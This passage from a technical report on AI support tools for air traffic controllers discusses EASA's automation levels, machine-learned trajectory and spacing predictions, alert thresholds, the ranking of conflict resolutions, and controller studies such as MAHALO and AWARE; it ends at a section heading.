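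These passages are consistent if the note covers only incidental actions. For example, a conflict tool might automatically record the controller's choice or remove a resolved conflict from the screen. Neither action instructs an aircraft, so it would be reasonable to ignore both when choosing a level. Sending a clearance would still belong at Level 2A. This is probably the most sensible reading, but EASA did not write that limit into the note.

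EASA's wording gives little support to the idea that Level 2A is only for longer sequences, because EASA also uses "course of actions" for what a person selects at Level 1B. Level 2A may still be meant for tasks with several steps, such as preparing an aircraft for landing, rather than single steps such as sending a message.

A supplier might prefer to rely on another rule. EASA tells applicants classifying a system to exclude tasks they have allocated to subsystems without machine learning. If a neural network ranks the remedies and ordinary code sends the one the controller picked, the supplier could exclude the sending and claim Level 1B. This rule would explain why EASA regards some automatic action as irrelevant to the level. However, it can't justify Level 1 in every case, because the same code could send the network's first choice without anyone's approval. The network would then be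 making the decision, which EASA rules out at Level 1.

Two accounts of the newer scheme suggest different levels for a tool that only sends the controller's choice. In its conference paper, EASA describes Level 2 systems as performing "automatic decisions or actions under human oversight". The "or" suggests that automatic action is enough for Level 2, even if a person decides. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* instead presents the boundaries as a series of questions about whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision and how much authority the AI has. None of these questions is about who carries out the decision, so such a tool might stay at Level 1. Both accounts are brief and neither addresses this case, so they don't settle which level applies.

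The 2024 wording still matters because *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking on AI, names that paper as the basis for the work. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for specific domains. Until EASA clarifies the boundary, a system that carries out a person's decision should count as Level 2A under the rule about doubt, if the action is part of the high-level task.

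### One tool in six variants

The example of the two airliners shows how small changes in a tool affect its level of automation. In all six variants below, the high-level task is to resolve conflicts, the end user is the controller, and the eventual solution is for the second aircraft to descend to flight level 260.

| Variant | How the clearance comes about | EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| Background data feed | The controller chooses it and speaks it | 0 in the newer scheme, or 1A if the link to a decision counts |
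| Conflict highlighted | The controller chooses it and speaks it | 1A |
| Three options ranked | The controller picks one and speaks it | 1B |
| One click | The controller picks one and the tool sends it | 2A, after applying the rule about doubt |
| Ten-second veto | The tool picks one and sends it unless the controller stops it | 2A if the controller can check every clearance, otherwise higher |
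| Alert on trouble | The tool picks one and sends it, and alerts a person only if there is trouble | 3A |

In the *background* variant, a model estimates the wind at each flight level and passes the result to an ordinary conflict detector. The controller never sees the estimate, so there is no direct interaction. It is less clear whether there is a "link to decision-making". If a bad estimate lowered the second aircraft's predicted ground speed from 480 to 440 knots, the forecast separation would rise from 2.8 to 5.4 miles and no alert would appear. The controller might then take no decision because of the model. A strict reading of EASA's condition would exclude almost every useful data feed in air traffic control from Level 0, and would make the model Level 1A. A looser reading, in which only a direct link counts, leaves it at Level 0.

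When the tool *highlights* the conflict, a model predicts both trajectories and marks the pair on the screen with the forecast distance. Prediction for the benefit of the end user is clearly within Level 1A. Marking only the second aircraft, as a hint to move that one, would be a small change to the display, but it could raise the level because the tool would then be helping the controller choose a remedy.

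The *ranked options* are the descent, a turn behind the first aircraft and a reduction in speed. This is EASA Level 1B because the tool supports a decision, but the controller makes it and issues the clearance by voice. The level would be the same if the tool suggested only the descent and let the controller accept or replace it, although a controller might treat a single recommendation very differently from a list of options.

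With the *one-click* tool, the controller makes the same choice from the same list, and then the tool composes the message and transmits it by data link. The action is automatic but not autonomous. It still raises the level, even though the controller could have spoken the message in a few seconds, because speaking a clearance gives the controller another chance to notice a slip, such as the wrong aircraft or flight level, and a click removes that chance.

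The *ten-second veto* is a bigger change. The tool selects the descent, shows a countdown and sends the clearance if the controller does nothing. This is an autonomous action because doing nothing doesn't count as approval. Like the landing system that continues unless the pilot intervenes, the tool can still be Level 2A if the controller can cross-check every decision.

Ten seconds might be enough for one conflict in quiet traffic, but not if three countdowns start together while the controller is talking to another crew. The airliners are almost five minutes from losing separation when the forecast appears, so the designer could allow a minute and still leave time to act.

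If the controller can't realistically check each clearance, the tool doesn't fit EASA's description of Level 2A. It doesn't clearly fit Level 2B either, because the controller would still need to be able to intervene in every action. The tool would also have to share an understanding of the situation with the controller and redivide the work in real time, which a countdown doesn't do. The applicant could redesign the veto or move to Level 3A, but shouldn't keep the lower level if controllers have no time to use the veto.

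In the *alert* variant, the tool handles conflicts by itself and alerts a person only when it detects a problem. This matches Level 3A, where the end user has limited authority upon alerting. If the tool has no data on the third aircraft at flight level 260, it may send the second airliner down without raising an alert, and the person would have no prompt to intervene. If nobody were available to receive the alert, the system would be Level 3B.

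If a supplier sells all six variants as modes of one product, the product is Level 3A everywhere under EASA's rules, even at a control centre that only uses the highlighting. A supplier who wants a Level 1A classification would do better to build a separate product that can only highlight. EASA doesn't specify whether a mode the supplier has permanently locked still counts toward the system's "full capability", so the supplier should settle that with the agency before development starts.

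## Designing support for gathering and analysing information

A tool that only highlights conflicts still has to merge data from several sources, remove some of it, predict where both aircraft will be and compare the result with a threshold. The tool looks simple to the controller, who sees only two symbols change colour and a forecast distance appear beside them. A designer chose how the tool does each step long before the controller came on duty, and each choice affects which pairs of aircraft the controller thinks about.

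### From data sources to the display

Radar positions, reported altitudes, flight plans and wind forecasts do not provide everything needed to predict an aircraft's trajectory. How fast an airliner climbs also depends on its mass and the speed the crew intend to fly, and ground systems often have neither figure.

Aircraft can fill some of these gaps by transmitting their own plans. SESAR JU's *Big data contributes to more precise trajectory prediction* describes a system in which aircraft send down their predicted climb and descent speeds, and the ground system combines them with weather data and known constraints. Aircraft in the upper airspace handled by the Maastricht control centre already send down their planned trajectories. According to Santurbano, this lets controllers identify discrepancies between the information on board and in the ground system. A better prediction model could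 not remove such a discrepancy, because if the crew have programmed a different route from the one in the ground system, the model would still be calculating from the wrong route.

The next step is filtering. Radar positions jitter, so software smooths them, for instance by averaging the last five reports. If reports arrive every five seconds, that average describes where the aircraft was ten seconds ago, so a turn shows up late. Filters also leave out some aircraft, such as those on the ground or far below the controller's airspace.

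The software then projects each flight forward and calculates how close every pair will come, horizontally and vertically. Only the last step applies a rule for what to display, which can be a number, a colour, a place in a list, or nothing.

### Learned climb and descent rates

EASA's 2024 concept paper works through two air traffic cases, both from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that manages traffic flows across Europe. The first is about the "4D trajectory", a flight's path in three dimensions plus the time at each point. On a normal day with 30,000 flights, EUROCONTROL's systems compute very roughly 300 million trajectories, because every position report or change of plan can trigger a new calculation. Their users include airline dispatchers, controllers and traffic managers.

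The existing software takes climb and descent rates from tables in BADA, EUROCONTROL's model of aircraft performance. In the use case, a neural network with six hidden layers estimates those rates instead. The developers trained it on flights from January 2018 to September 2020, which gave about 370 million samples after cleaning. They smoothed the recorded rates and removed "yo-yo flights", which climb and descend several times. They also removed rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic. That figure is probably a misprint, since airliners routinely climb faster and removing those rates cut only about 0.1% of the data.

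The developers started with some 40 candidate inputs and ended with ten:

- the aircraft's type, registration and operator
- the latitude and longitude of the departure and destination airports (four inputs)
- the day of the year
- the climb rate in the existing forecast
- the lower edge of the altitude band in question

They had calculated wind speed and direction relative to the aircraft, but neither is on the final list.

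The developers replayed three days of traffic with the old calculation and the new one. The average error measure fell by 6.1% on 10 August 2020, 5.5% on 14 February 2020 and 4.6% on 18 December 2020. EASA calls these improvements significant but does not state what the underlying numbers measure, so their value to a controller is hard to judge. The first two days fall within the period that supplied the training data. The December day falls after it and is therefore the fairest test of the three. It shows the smallest gain, but one day is too little to establish a decline.

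The safety measures around the network are more thorough than this evaluation. The surrounding software must check each prediction against set criteria, raise an alarm if predictions take too long, and fall back on the BADA tables when something is wrong. But the safety assessment assumes that the network cannot produce incorrect rates for several different flights in a row, because testing would have exposed such a fault. This assumption is weak because a new type of aircraft could cause similar errors on every flight, and the developers had not yet tested the network with unknown aircraft types or airports. Krastev (2021) described it as "under exploratory development" in *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation*, the project's safety case.

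EASA puts the system at Level 1A because it only makes the climb and descent phases more precise and does not suggest any action. EASA adds that a human "or a machine" makes the decisions based on the trajectory, several steps removed from the prediction. The level therefore applies only to the prediction. If another program used the trajectory to delay a flight automatically, that program would need its own classification.

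More recent research has moved beyond replacing one table. Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025) built a flight model that combines known equations of motion with learned components, and trained it on data from onboard recorders. It reproduced recorded trajectories more accurately than a method based on BADA, particularly in descent. The gain could be smaller in a control room, because it is harder to forecast a flight when the aircraft's mass is unknown on the ground than to reproduce a recorded one.

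### Spacing aircraft on final approach

The second case concerns aircraft lining up to land. Each leaves a wake of turbulent air, and the aircraft behind must stay far enough back for the wake to weaken. Controllers traditionally look up a minimum distance for each pair of aircraft types. In a strong headwind this wastes runway capacity, because aircraft take longer to cover the same distance over the ground.

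In an invented example, the minimum separation is 4 nautical miles and the following aircraft has a ground speed of 150 knots, so it arrives 96 seconds after the leader. With a 30-knot headwind, its ground speed drops to 120 knots and the gap grows to 120 seconds. If every pair were like this one, the runway would handle 30 landings an hour instead of 37 or 38. Keeping the original 96-second gap in that wind would require a separation of only 3.2 nautical miles.

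Time-based separation does this, but controllers can't see seconds on a radar screen, so a tool converts the time into a distance and draws a marker behind the leading aircraft. This marker, the final target distance, shows the separation that must remain when the leader reaches the runway. A second marker, the initial target distance, allows for the leader slowing down before the follower does. If the follower is 30 knots faster for two minutes, the gap shrinks by a mile, so the controller needs to start with an extra mile. According to EUROCONTROL, approach controllers use both markers, while tower controllers use only the final one.

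The inputs are the landing sequence, surveillance data and weather data. For the final marker, one learned model predicts how long the follower will take to fly each part of the approach. Further models calculate buffers for the uncertainty in that prediction. The tool then combines the results with the other rules:

wake distance = min(D, max(d50, d10, d1))

final target distance = max(R, wake distance, d_runway)

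Here D is the traditional distance minimum and R is the minimum radar separation. The distance d_runway gives the leader time to leave the runway. The values d50, d10 and d1 correspond to three safety targets. The developers first measure the time gaps between aircraft flying exactly at the traditional minimum in light wind. Under the new method, at most 50% of pairs may fall below the median of those gaps, at most 10% below their tenth percentile and at most 1% below their first percentile.

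Suppose D is 4 miles, the three time-based distances are 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4, R is 3 and d_runway is 3.6 (all invented). The wake distance is 3.4 miles, but the marker appears at 3.6 because the runway requires more spacing. A better forecast of runway occupancy might allow closer spacing for that pair, but a better wake calculation would not. *Prediction of Arrival Runway Occupancy Time and Exit Taxiway Using ADS-B Trajectories* reports a mean absolute error of 3.95 seconds for such a forecast, which is about 0.15 miles at 140 knots.

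The tool uses the learned models only for pairs where they have met the targets in tests on separate data. The developers check this for each aircraft type, airline, runway and range of wind conditions. Where the error rate is too high or the data too sparse, the tool switches to a more conservative calculation without machine learning. This handles unfamiliar input better than the approach in the climb-rate case, because the developers establish where the models work before anyone relies on them.

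EASA reports targets for this system but no measured results. De Visscher, Stempfel and Rooseleer describe three applications of a framework for machine learning in safety-critical tools, which they tested for three major European airports. EUROCONTROL still lists the need to retrain at each airport as a constraint. The clearest operational figure is for a different product, Intelligent Approach, with which SESAR JU reports that Schiphol could land three to six more aircraft per hour on each runway in strong winds. This suggests how much time-based spacing can help, but not how much machine learning adds to it.

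The classification is less straightforward than in the first case because the two markers have different levels. EASA puts the final marker at Level 1A because it gives controllers a required distance that they previously got from a table. The initial marker is Level 1B because it is new and controllers have no training in working it out for themselves, and this makes the whole system Level 1B. Yet the final marker constrains the controller more, despite its lower level. The controller may space aircraft closer or further apart than the initial marker indicates, provided the final separation is safe, but may not space them closer than the final marker indicates.

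### How much to trust a forecast distance

Both cases try to make predictions more accurate. How much this helps a controller depends on how close the forecast is to the limit. In another invented example, a tool forecasts that two aircraft at the same level will pass 8 nautical miles apart, and the minimum separation is 5. Suppose the forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 miles. The minimum is then 3 miles, or 1.5 standard deviations, below the forecast, and the chance that the aircraft pass closer than the minimum is 6.7%. If a better model reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 miles, the minimum is two standard deviations below the forecast, and the chance drops to 2.3%.

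| Forecast closest distance | Chance of less than 5 miles, standard deviation 2 | Chance of less than 5 miles, standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 miles | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 6 miles | 31% | 25% |
| 4 miles | 69% | 75% |

Better accuracy lowers the estimated risk for pairs that look safe and raises it for pairs that look unsafe, so the two groups become easier to tell apart. It helps much less with the pair at 6 miles, which remains doubtful with either model.

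The calculation also assumes that the estimates are too high as often as they are too low. If the more precise model overestimated distances by an average of 1 mile, the real chance for the first pair would be 9.1%, worse than with the less precise but unbiased model. A developer who reports only the spread of the errors could miss this.

### When to raise an alert

A designer has to turn such probabilities into a rule for when to alert. If the tool alerts whenever the chance of falling below the minimum exceeds 5%, the pair at 8 miles triggers an alert with the first model but not with the second. With the first model, any pair forecast to pass within about 8.3 miles triggers an alert. Raising the threshold to 30% would reduce that distance to about 6 miles and produce far fewer alerts. But a pair forecast to pass at 7 miles would then get no alert, although about one in six such pairs would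 lose separation if nobody intervened.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose, in another invented example, that a tool checks 200 pairs of aircraft, roughly the number of possible pairs among 20 aircraft, and 2 of them are true conflicts. The tool detects 98% of true conflicts and wrongly flags 3% of the other pairs. On average it gives about 2 true alerts (0.98 × 2) and 6 false ones (0.03 × 198), so about three in four alerts are false. Detecting every true conflict would hardly change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 3% to 1% would leave about 2 false alerts, so about half of all alerts would be true.

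The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of aircraft, so a threshold that works in light traffic may produce too many false alerts to be useful when traffic is heavy. Forty aircraft make 780 pairs, and at the same 3% rate the tool would give about 23 false alerts.

False alerts take up a controller's attention from the start, and their effect on trust is discussed later. *Flight Level Prediction with a Deep Feedforward* proposes better altitude forecasts as a way to reduce false alarms while keeping missed conflicts reasonably low. It does not give a figure for the miss rate, because that depends on how controllers work. This seems right, since a controller who scans every pair of aircraft anyway can tolerate a detector that misses a few conflicts, while one who looks only at highlighted pairs can't. The developer therefore cannot choose the threshold from the test data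 alone.

Look-ahead time, or how far into the future the tool searches, involves a similar compromise. An error of 10 knots in one aircraft's speed puts it 0.8 miles out of place after five minutes and 3.3 miles after twenty. Climbing aircraft are even harder to predict. If the predicted climb rate is wrong by 300 feet per minute, the altitude is wrong by 1,500 feet after five minutes, which is more than the vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet. This is why the automatic detectors in Save's study produced so many nuisance alerts where traffic was climbing and descending.

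A short look-ahead avoids most of these errors but leaves less time to act. Designers can use two horizons, perhaps an unobtrusive list of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and a highlight on the radar picture for those within 8 minutes. They also have to stop the highlight from flickering on and off with every new radar report when a pair is close to the threshold. Requiring two successive forecasts above the threshold would help, though the alert would come slightly later.

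### Showing uncertainty and missing data

A tool that displays "8.0" beside a pair of aircraft overstates its precision. If the standard deviation is 2 miles, the range that should contain the true distance 95% of the time is 4.1 to 11.9 miles, which includes distances below the minimum. If the standard deviation is 1.5 miles, the range is 5.1 to 10.9 miles, all of it above the minimum. The designer could show that range, a probability, or a shaded band that widens along each predicted path.

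All of these take time to read, and a probability such as "6.7%" also does not show what would reduce the risk. A wide band along one aircraft's climb shows the controller where the uncertainty is, and the controller could then ask that crew for their climb rate.

The final approach tool avoids the problem by adding a margin for uncertainty to the distance it shows. A less certain prediction moves the marker further back, so the controller sees one line and no probabilities. This works because the safe response to more uncertainty on final approach is always to leave more space. En-route traffic has no single safe response, because moving one aircraft away from an uncertain conflict may bring it closer to a third aircraft.

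EASA offers little guidance on these choices at Level 1A. It expects such a system to work much like existing ones, so it requires no special explanations and refers developers to existing standards for interface design. Those standards are detailed for flight decks, but developers of Level 1A tools for controllers have less to follow. EASA acknowledges in the same paper that European rules do not require developers to consider human factors when designing air traffic management equipment, and it points instead to assessment methods from SESAR and EUROCONTROL.

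Missing data is more dangerous than doubtful data because it can look as if there is no problem. Suppose the altitude report from an aircraft at flight level 260 drops out and the detector skips every pair that includes that aircraft. The screen shows no highlight, just as it would if there were no conflict. A safer display would mark the aircraft as "not checked". The tool could also keep using the last known altitude for a short time, as long as it shows how old the value is.

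Data outside the conditions the developers tested can be harder to notice, because the model still produces an answer. The software library in the climb-rate case lets developers specify how to replace invalid inputs with acceptable values. This keeps the service running, but an unknown aircraft type could then receive a plausible climb rate that belongs to a different aircraft. EASA expects developers to warn the end user of unsafe operating conditions early enough for corrective action, and to include procedures for such warnings in training. Switching to an older method without telling the controller may be fine when that method is nearly as accurate. If it is much less accurate, the controller needs to know which method produced the forecast, because the right amount of extra space has changed.

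### What drops out of view

Suppose a list has room for only five of the eight alerts from the earlier example and puts the soonest at the top. If one of the two true conflicts is the furthest away in time, it will be off the screen while the controller works through several false ones. Sorting by probability might bring it to the top, but could push down a less certain conflict that is only three minutes away. The order of the list therefore affects which problems the controller considers first, and possibly which ones they consider at all, even though the tool recommends no resolution and the controller still makes every decision.

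Forecasts can influence traffic managers' decisions in the same way, even when the forecasting model doesn't suggest any action. If an area can handle 40 flights an hour and the predicted climb rates put 41 in it, a traffic manager may start looking for flights to delay. If a different model predicts that two of those flights will climb above the area sooner, the count is 39 and the manager doesn't consider a delay.

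In an EASA use case on aircraft corrosion, a system could send the maintenance engineer either a weekly report on every aircraft or a warning when corrosion in one area of an aircraft reaches a set threshold. The prediction could be the same in both versions, but EASA treats the choice between them as the deciding difference between Level 1A and Level 1B. The warning steers the engineer more, because someone has already decided how much corrosion deserves attention. By the same reasoning, a conflict detector that raises alerts unprompted is closer to Level 1B than one that responds only when the controller checks a planned climb. EASA uses the second kind as its air traffic example of Level 1A.

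Designers cannot avoid steering altogether, since a screen that shows all 200 pairs with equal prominence would hide the two conflicts just as effectively. But controllers can correct for a filter more easily if they can see it working. The list could show "3 more" at the bottom and let the controller change the sorting or check any pair, including those below the threshold. Developers can also record which conflicts controllers found without the tool's help. Those cases are the best evidence of what the filter leaves out, and an accuracy figure based only on the alerts would exclude them.

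## Designing support for decisions

If a tool only highlights the two airliners at flight level 270, the controller has to work out what to do about them. A Level 1B tool does some of that work by suggesting one or more manoeuvres in response to the forecast of 2.8 miles. It generates possible manoeuvres, discards those that would cause a conflict with other traffic, and usually ranks the rest.

### From a conflict to a list of options

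A tool can't try everything. Headings in steps of 5 degrees already give 72 directions for each aircraft, before any change of level or speed. Designers therefore usually start from a short menu. AWARE, a SESAR project, is building an AI assistant for en-route controllers. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe the five kinds of manoeuvre that its resolution module considers for either aircraft:

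- an early climb to the cruising or exit level in the flight plan
- a direct route to a later waypoint
- a delay to a planned climb or descent
- a change of 1,000 or 2,000 feet
- levelling off partway through a climb or descent

Each candidate gives one aircraft a new predicted trajectory, which the tool has to compare with all other traffic, including any third aircraft at flight level 260. AWARE's module makes this comparison three times for every candidate, with the manoeuvre starting immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, because the controller needs time to read the suggestion and pass it to the crew. A candidate counts as conflict-free only if it passes all three checks.

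A more demanding version of the check simulates what could go wrong. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Mallard that tests each manoeuvre under different winds and slow pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which communication fails and every aircraft continues on its last clearance. If a manoeuvre creates a new conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that one too, or goes back and tries a different manoeuvre. The researchers designed Mallard to issue clearances itself, so it is not a Level 1 system. However, a Level 1B tool could check its own suggestions in the same way. So far the researchers have reported only preliminary tests in simplified scenarios.

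The range of options a support tool considers matters as much as how it checks them. The AWARE researchers took real flights over Switzerland and changed their entry times to create conflicts. In one case, a cruising aircraft and a descending one were two minutes from their closest point. Every change of level led to a problem with other traffic. The only valid solutions the module found were to send the cruising aircraft direct to the second or the third waypoint on its route, and both would have required coordination with the next sector.

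The module does not generate small turns or speed changes, which the researchers left for future work. Yet in interviews after trials at the Malmö control centre in November 2025, nine controllers described turns, direct routes and speed changes as their usual first choices. If the module finds no solution, it alerts the controller. The alert means only that none of the manoeuvres the module can generate would work, so controllers need to know which ones it leaves out.

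### Scoring three resolutions

Suppose the third aircraft at flight level 260 rules out the descent, and three options remain for the second airliner. It could climb to flight level 280, turn 10 degrees to pass behind the first aircraft, or slow down by 40 knots. The tool gives each option a penalty from 0 to 10 for delay, fuel and the controller's workload, multiplies each penalty by a weight and adds the results. The lowest score wins. The penalties and weights here are invented:

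| Option | Delay | Fuel | Workload | Score with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to flight level 280 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Turn 10 degrees | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Slow by 40 knots | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

With the first set of weights, the climb scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7 and comes first, followed by the turn and the speed change. The second set puts more weight on fuel and reverses the order, although the aircraft, the forecast and the penalties are the same. A point of delay counts as much as two and a half points of fuel under the first set, but only a third of a point under the second. Whoever chose the weights has therefore made part of the decision before the controller sees the list.

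The score also leaves out how far apart each option would keep the aircraft, which is about 8 miles for the turn but only 5.4 miles for the speed change. The controllers in the AWARE interviews considered buffers of 2 to 5 miles beyond the minimum appropriate en route. If the tool discarded every option that kept aircraft at the same level less than 7 miles apart, the speed change would be removed and the turn would rank first under the fuel-heavy weights. The ranking can therefore depend on the threshold for discarding options as well as on the weights.

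AWARE's module uses a fixed order of criteria instead of weights. It first prefers manoeuvres that cause no later conflicts and need no further clearance to return the aircraft to its route. Next it considers the benefit to the flight, then the size of any level change, then which aircraft is further from the closest point, and finally the effect on the route. A fixed order avoids arguments about exact weights, but it is no more neutral than weighting, because a large gain on a later criterion can never make up for a small loss on an earlier one.

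The researchers based the ranking on advice from air traffic control experts, but it differs from what the interviewed controllers described. The module ranks an early climb to the planned cruising level as more beneficial to the flight than a direct route. The controllers generally saw changes of level as more intrusive and used them when horizontal and speed solutions would not work.

### One option, several, or the whole space

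Another approach is to show the controller which actions are safe and rank none of them. Researchers have developed several such displays, and Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, compare three:

- The Solution Space Diagram marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict in red around the selected aircraft.
- The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the conflict zones along the aircraft's track.
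- The Travel Space Representation marks the places where the controller could safely put one extra waypoint.

In 2024 the Maastricht control centre began operational use of a display called LORD, which works on the same principle as the Solution Space Diagram.

These displays leave more of the decision to the controller, who can choose a heading that no ranking would have put first. But controllers don't necessarily find efficient solutions this way. For instance, if a display allows only one extra waypoint, the controller may miss a better route with two. The designer still decides how much separation counts as safe, which determines how much of the screen turns red.

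Zou and colleagues used the same idea to build a route-finding algorithm that allows several waypoints. Its fastest version took 3.69 milliseconds on average to find a path in a Dutch sector. At that speed, a tool could redraw the safe routes while a controller moves a waypoint around the screen. The researchers expect controllers to find the method easier to interpret than other algorithms, but they did not test this with users.

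Most controllers in the AWARE interviews wanted to explore possible resolutions before issuing a clearance, and many preferred to see several. When very busy, some would accept a single suggestion if they trusted the system and could apply it quickly. A tool could therefore show more options in quiet traffic and fewer in heavy traffic. But controllers would then depend most on the designer's ranking when they had the least opportunity to question it.

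Numbering the options can make a weak preference look strong. With weights halfway between the two sets in the example, the climb scores 4.05, the turn 4.15 and the speed change 4.20. These differences are much too small to matter, but a list numbered 1 to 3 would hide this. The tool could instead show the three as equally good and give the delay, fuel and workload for each.

The same problem arises if the tool preselects the top option, so that the controller can accept the climb with one keystroke but needs several to choose the turn. The extra effort is trivial, but preselecting the climb also presents it as the normal answer. If the scores are close, it would be better to preselect nothing.

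### MAHALO: advice that matches the controller's style

No set of weights will suit every controller, so a designer might try to adapt the advice to the person. The SESAR project MAHALO tested this with an AI system that suggested turns to resolve conflicts. It ran two simulations between December 2021 and April 2022, according to *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They analysed 32 of the 34 controllers (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden), excluding two whose data were faulty.

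Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a simulated agent that handled routine traffic and asked them to respond to its advice about conflicts. The advice came in three types:

- *personal* advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions
- *group* advice followed the solutions of the controllers as a group
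- *optimised* advice ignored their preferences and aimed to avoid loss of separation with little deviation from the route

The researchers also varied how much information the screen showed. The lowest level showed only a line for the suggested heading. The middle level added the Solution Space Diagram, and the highest added a text explanation that included the target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two scenarios, for 18 runs each.

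The three types of advice differed in how well controllers agreed with them, but not consistently:

| Simulation | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Result for controllers' agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 miles | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 miles | No overall difference between the types |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice |
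| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice |

How much the controllers changed the advice also varied. In Italy's scenario A, the separation they achieved differed from the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advice. In Sweden's scenario A, the averages were 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 miles for personal advice.

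This is partly because "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, the optimised advice came early and aimed for a fairly tight separation, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for a much larger one. The personal advice also had problems, because the researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each person and instead built the advice from patterns in the earlier solutions. Most controllers had not resolved the same conflict the same way each time, so they had no single style to copy.

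Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their data support only the narrower claim that controllers respond better to advice that aims for roughly the separation they prefer. Letting controllers set that distance themselves, within safe limits, would be simpler than training a model on each person. The researchers suggest investigating such a setting.

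Showing controllers more detail about the advice had no significant overall effect, though their responses tended to be less favourable. The extra detail let them see the advice's target separation, and those who preferred a different distance tended to change it. In Italy's scenario B, at the highest level of detail, controllers whose preferences were close to the optimised advice typically left its separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 miles. With only nine people in each group, this is weak evidence that a good explanation can reduce acceptance by giving people a reason to disagree.

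A high acceptance rate is a poor measure of a tool that advises controllers, because they should reject advice that doesn't suit the traffic. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the MAHALO controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it first.

### Explaining a suggestion

EASA expects a system to explain its outputs to the end user from Level 1B upward. It calls this operational explainability, to distinguish it from the explanations that engineers and investigators need. Under the 2024 guidance, the applicant should consider whether each output that matters to the task needs an explanation. The explanation should be clear and help the user judge whether the suggestion is appropriate. The applicant also has to decide how detailed the explanation should be and when it should appear, and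 let the user ask for more.

EASA's list of possible contents includes the system's goal, its sources of data, the weight of each factor and any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk. A controller who sees the climb at the top of the three resolutions should therefore be able to find out that the tool gave delay a weight of 0.5. Without that information, the controller can't tell whether the climb is better for this traffic or ranks first only because someone generally prefers punctual flights.

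Explanations also have to be valid, but EASA doesn't describe how to demonstrate this. Suppose the tool ranks the climb first because of the weight it gives to delay, but labels it "the safest option". The controller would have no easy way to notice the error. A developer could test an explanation by changing the stated cause in a simulation. If the explanation for a missing descent option is traffic at flight level 260, removing that aircraft should make the descent option reappear.

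Training can provide part of the explanation. EASA notes that what users learn beforehand helps them interpret a system's behaviour during operations. But *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow the reasoning of complex AI unless the system adds an explanation.

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs) from four countries about how much explanation they want from AI systems. They asked the controllers to imagine a busy sector where an AI system suggested turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then went through 11 reasons for wanting an explanation, such as checking safety or settling a disagreement with the system.

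All eight controllers would accept the advice if it matched their own assessment, and seven said they would not need an explanation in that case. When they disagreed with the advice, rejection was more common than acceptance, and only half wanted to know the system's reasons. One controller said there was usually no need for an explanation after rejecting a suggestion. Another thought an explanation could completely change a decision, particularly if the system had noticed something the controller had missed.

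The controllers most often wanted explanations after the event. All eight wanted them for writing reports and seven for explaining a decision to a supervisor, but they tended to rank these two purposes among the least important of the 11. Their answers suggest keeping explanations short during operations and storing the details for later, although eight people's answers about an imaginary system can't show how controllers would behave in live traffic.

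Several controllers suggested ways to do this, including a "Why?" button that opens a short text or highlights the relevant traffic. For the climb, the text could read "Descent blocked by traffic at FL260. Turn needs a second clearance." This explanation of why the tool ranked the climb above the alternatives is more useful to a controller who was considering the descent than a description of how the algorithm works.

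### Accepting, changing and rejecting advice

In the AWARE trials, a small window beside the aircraft's label showed one manoeuvre, which the controller accepted with a left click or cancelled with a right click. This is quick, but a controller who likes the turn but wants a different heading has no way to say so.

MAHALO's interface let controllers accept the advice, "nudge" the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. In Sweden, controllers could also reject the advice and then instruct the other aircraft in the conflict. The Italian version had no reject button, so controllers there had to work with the aircraft the system had chosen. Some of the acceptance recorded in Italy may therefore reflect the limits of the interface.

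When a controller amends a suggestion, the tool has to check it again, because a small change can remove most of the margin. If the controller reduces the second airliner's turn from 10 degrees to 5, the closest distance falls from about 8 miles to 5.4. A display that updates this distance as the controller adjusts the heading would show the reduced margin before anyone speaks to the crew.

At Level 1B, accepting a suggestion should only record the controller's choice, because a click that also sends the clearance probably puts the tool at Level 2A. The AWARE researchers place even their advisory mode at Level 2A, although they say the controller is responsible for every task and decision in it.

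When a controller rejects a suggestion, the warning about the conflict should remain, because the conflict is still unresolved. The tool should not keep repeating the rejected suggestion. The controllers in the AWARE interviews asked to be able to silence alerts they had assessed and bring them back later.

### When advice expires or nobody answers

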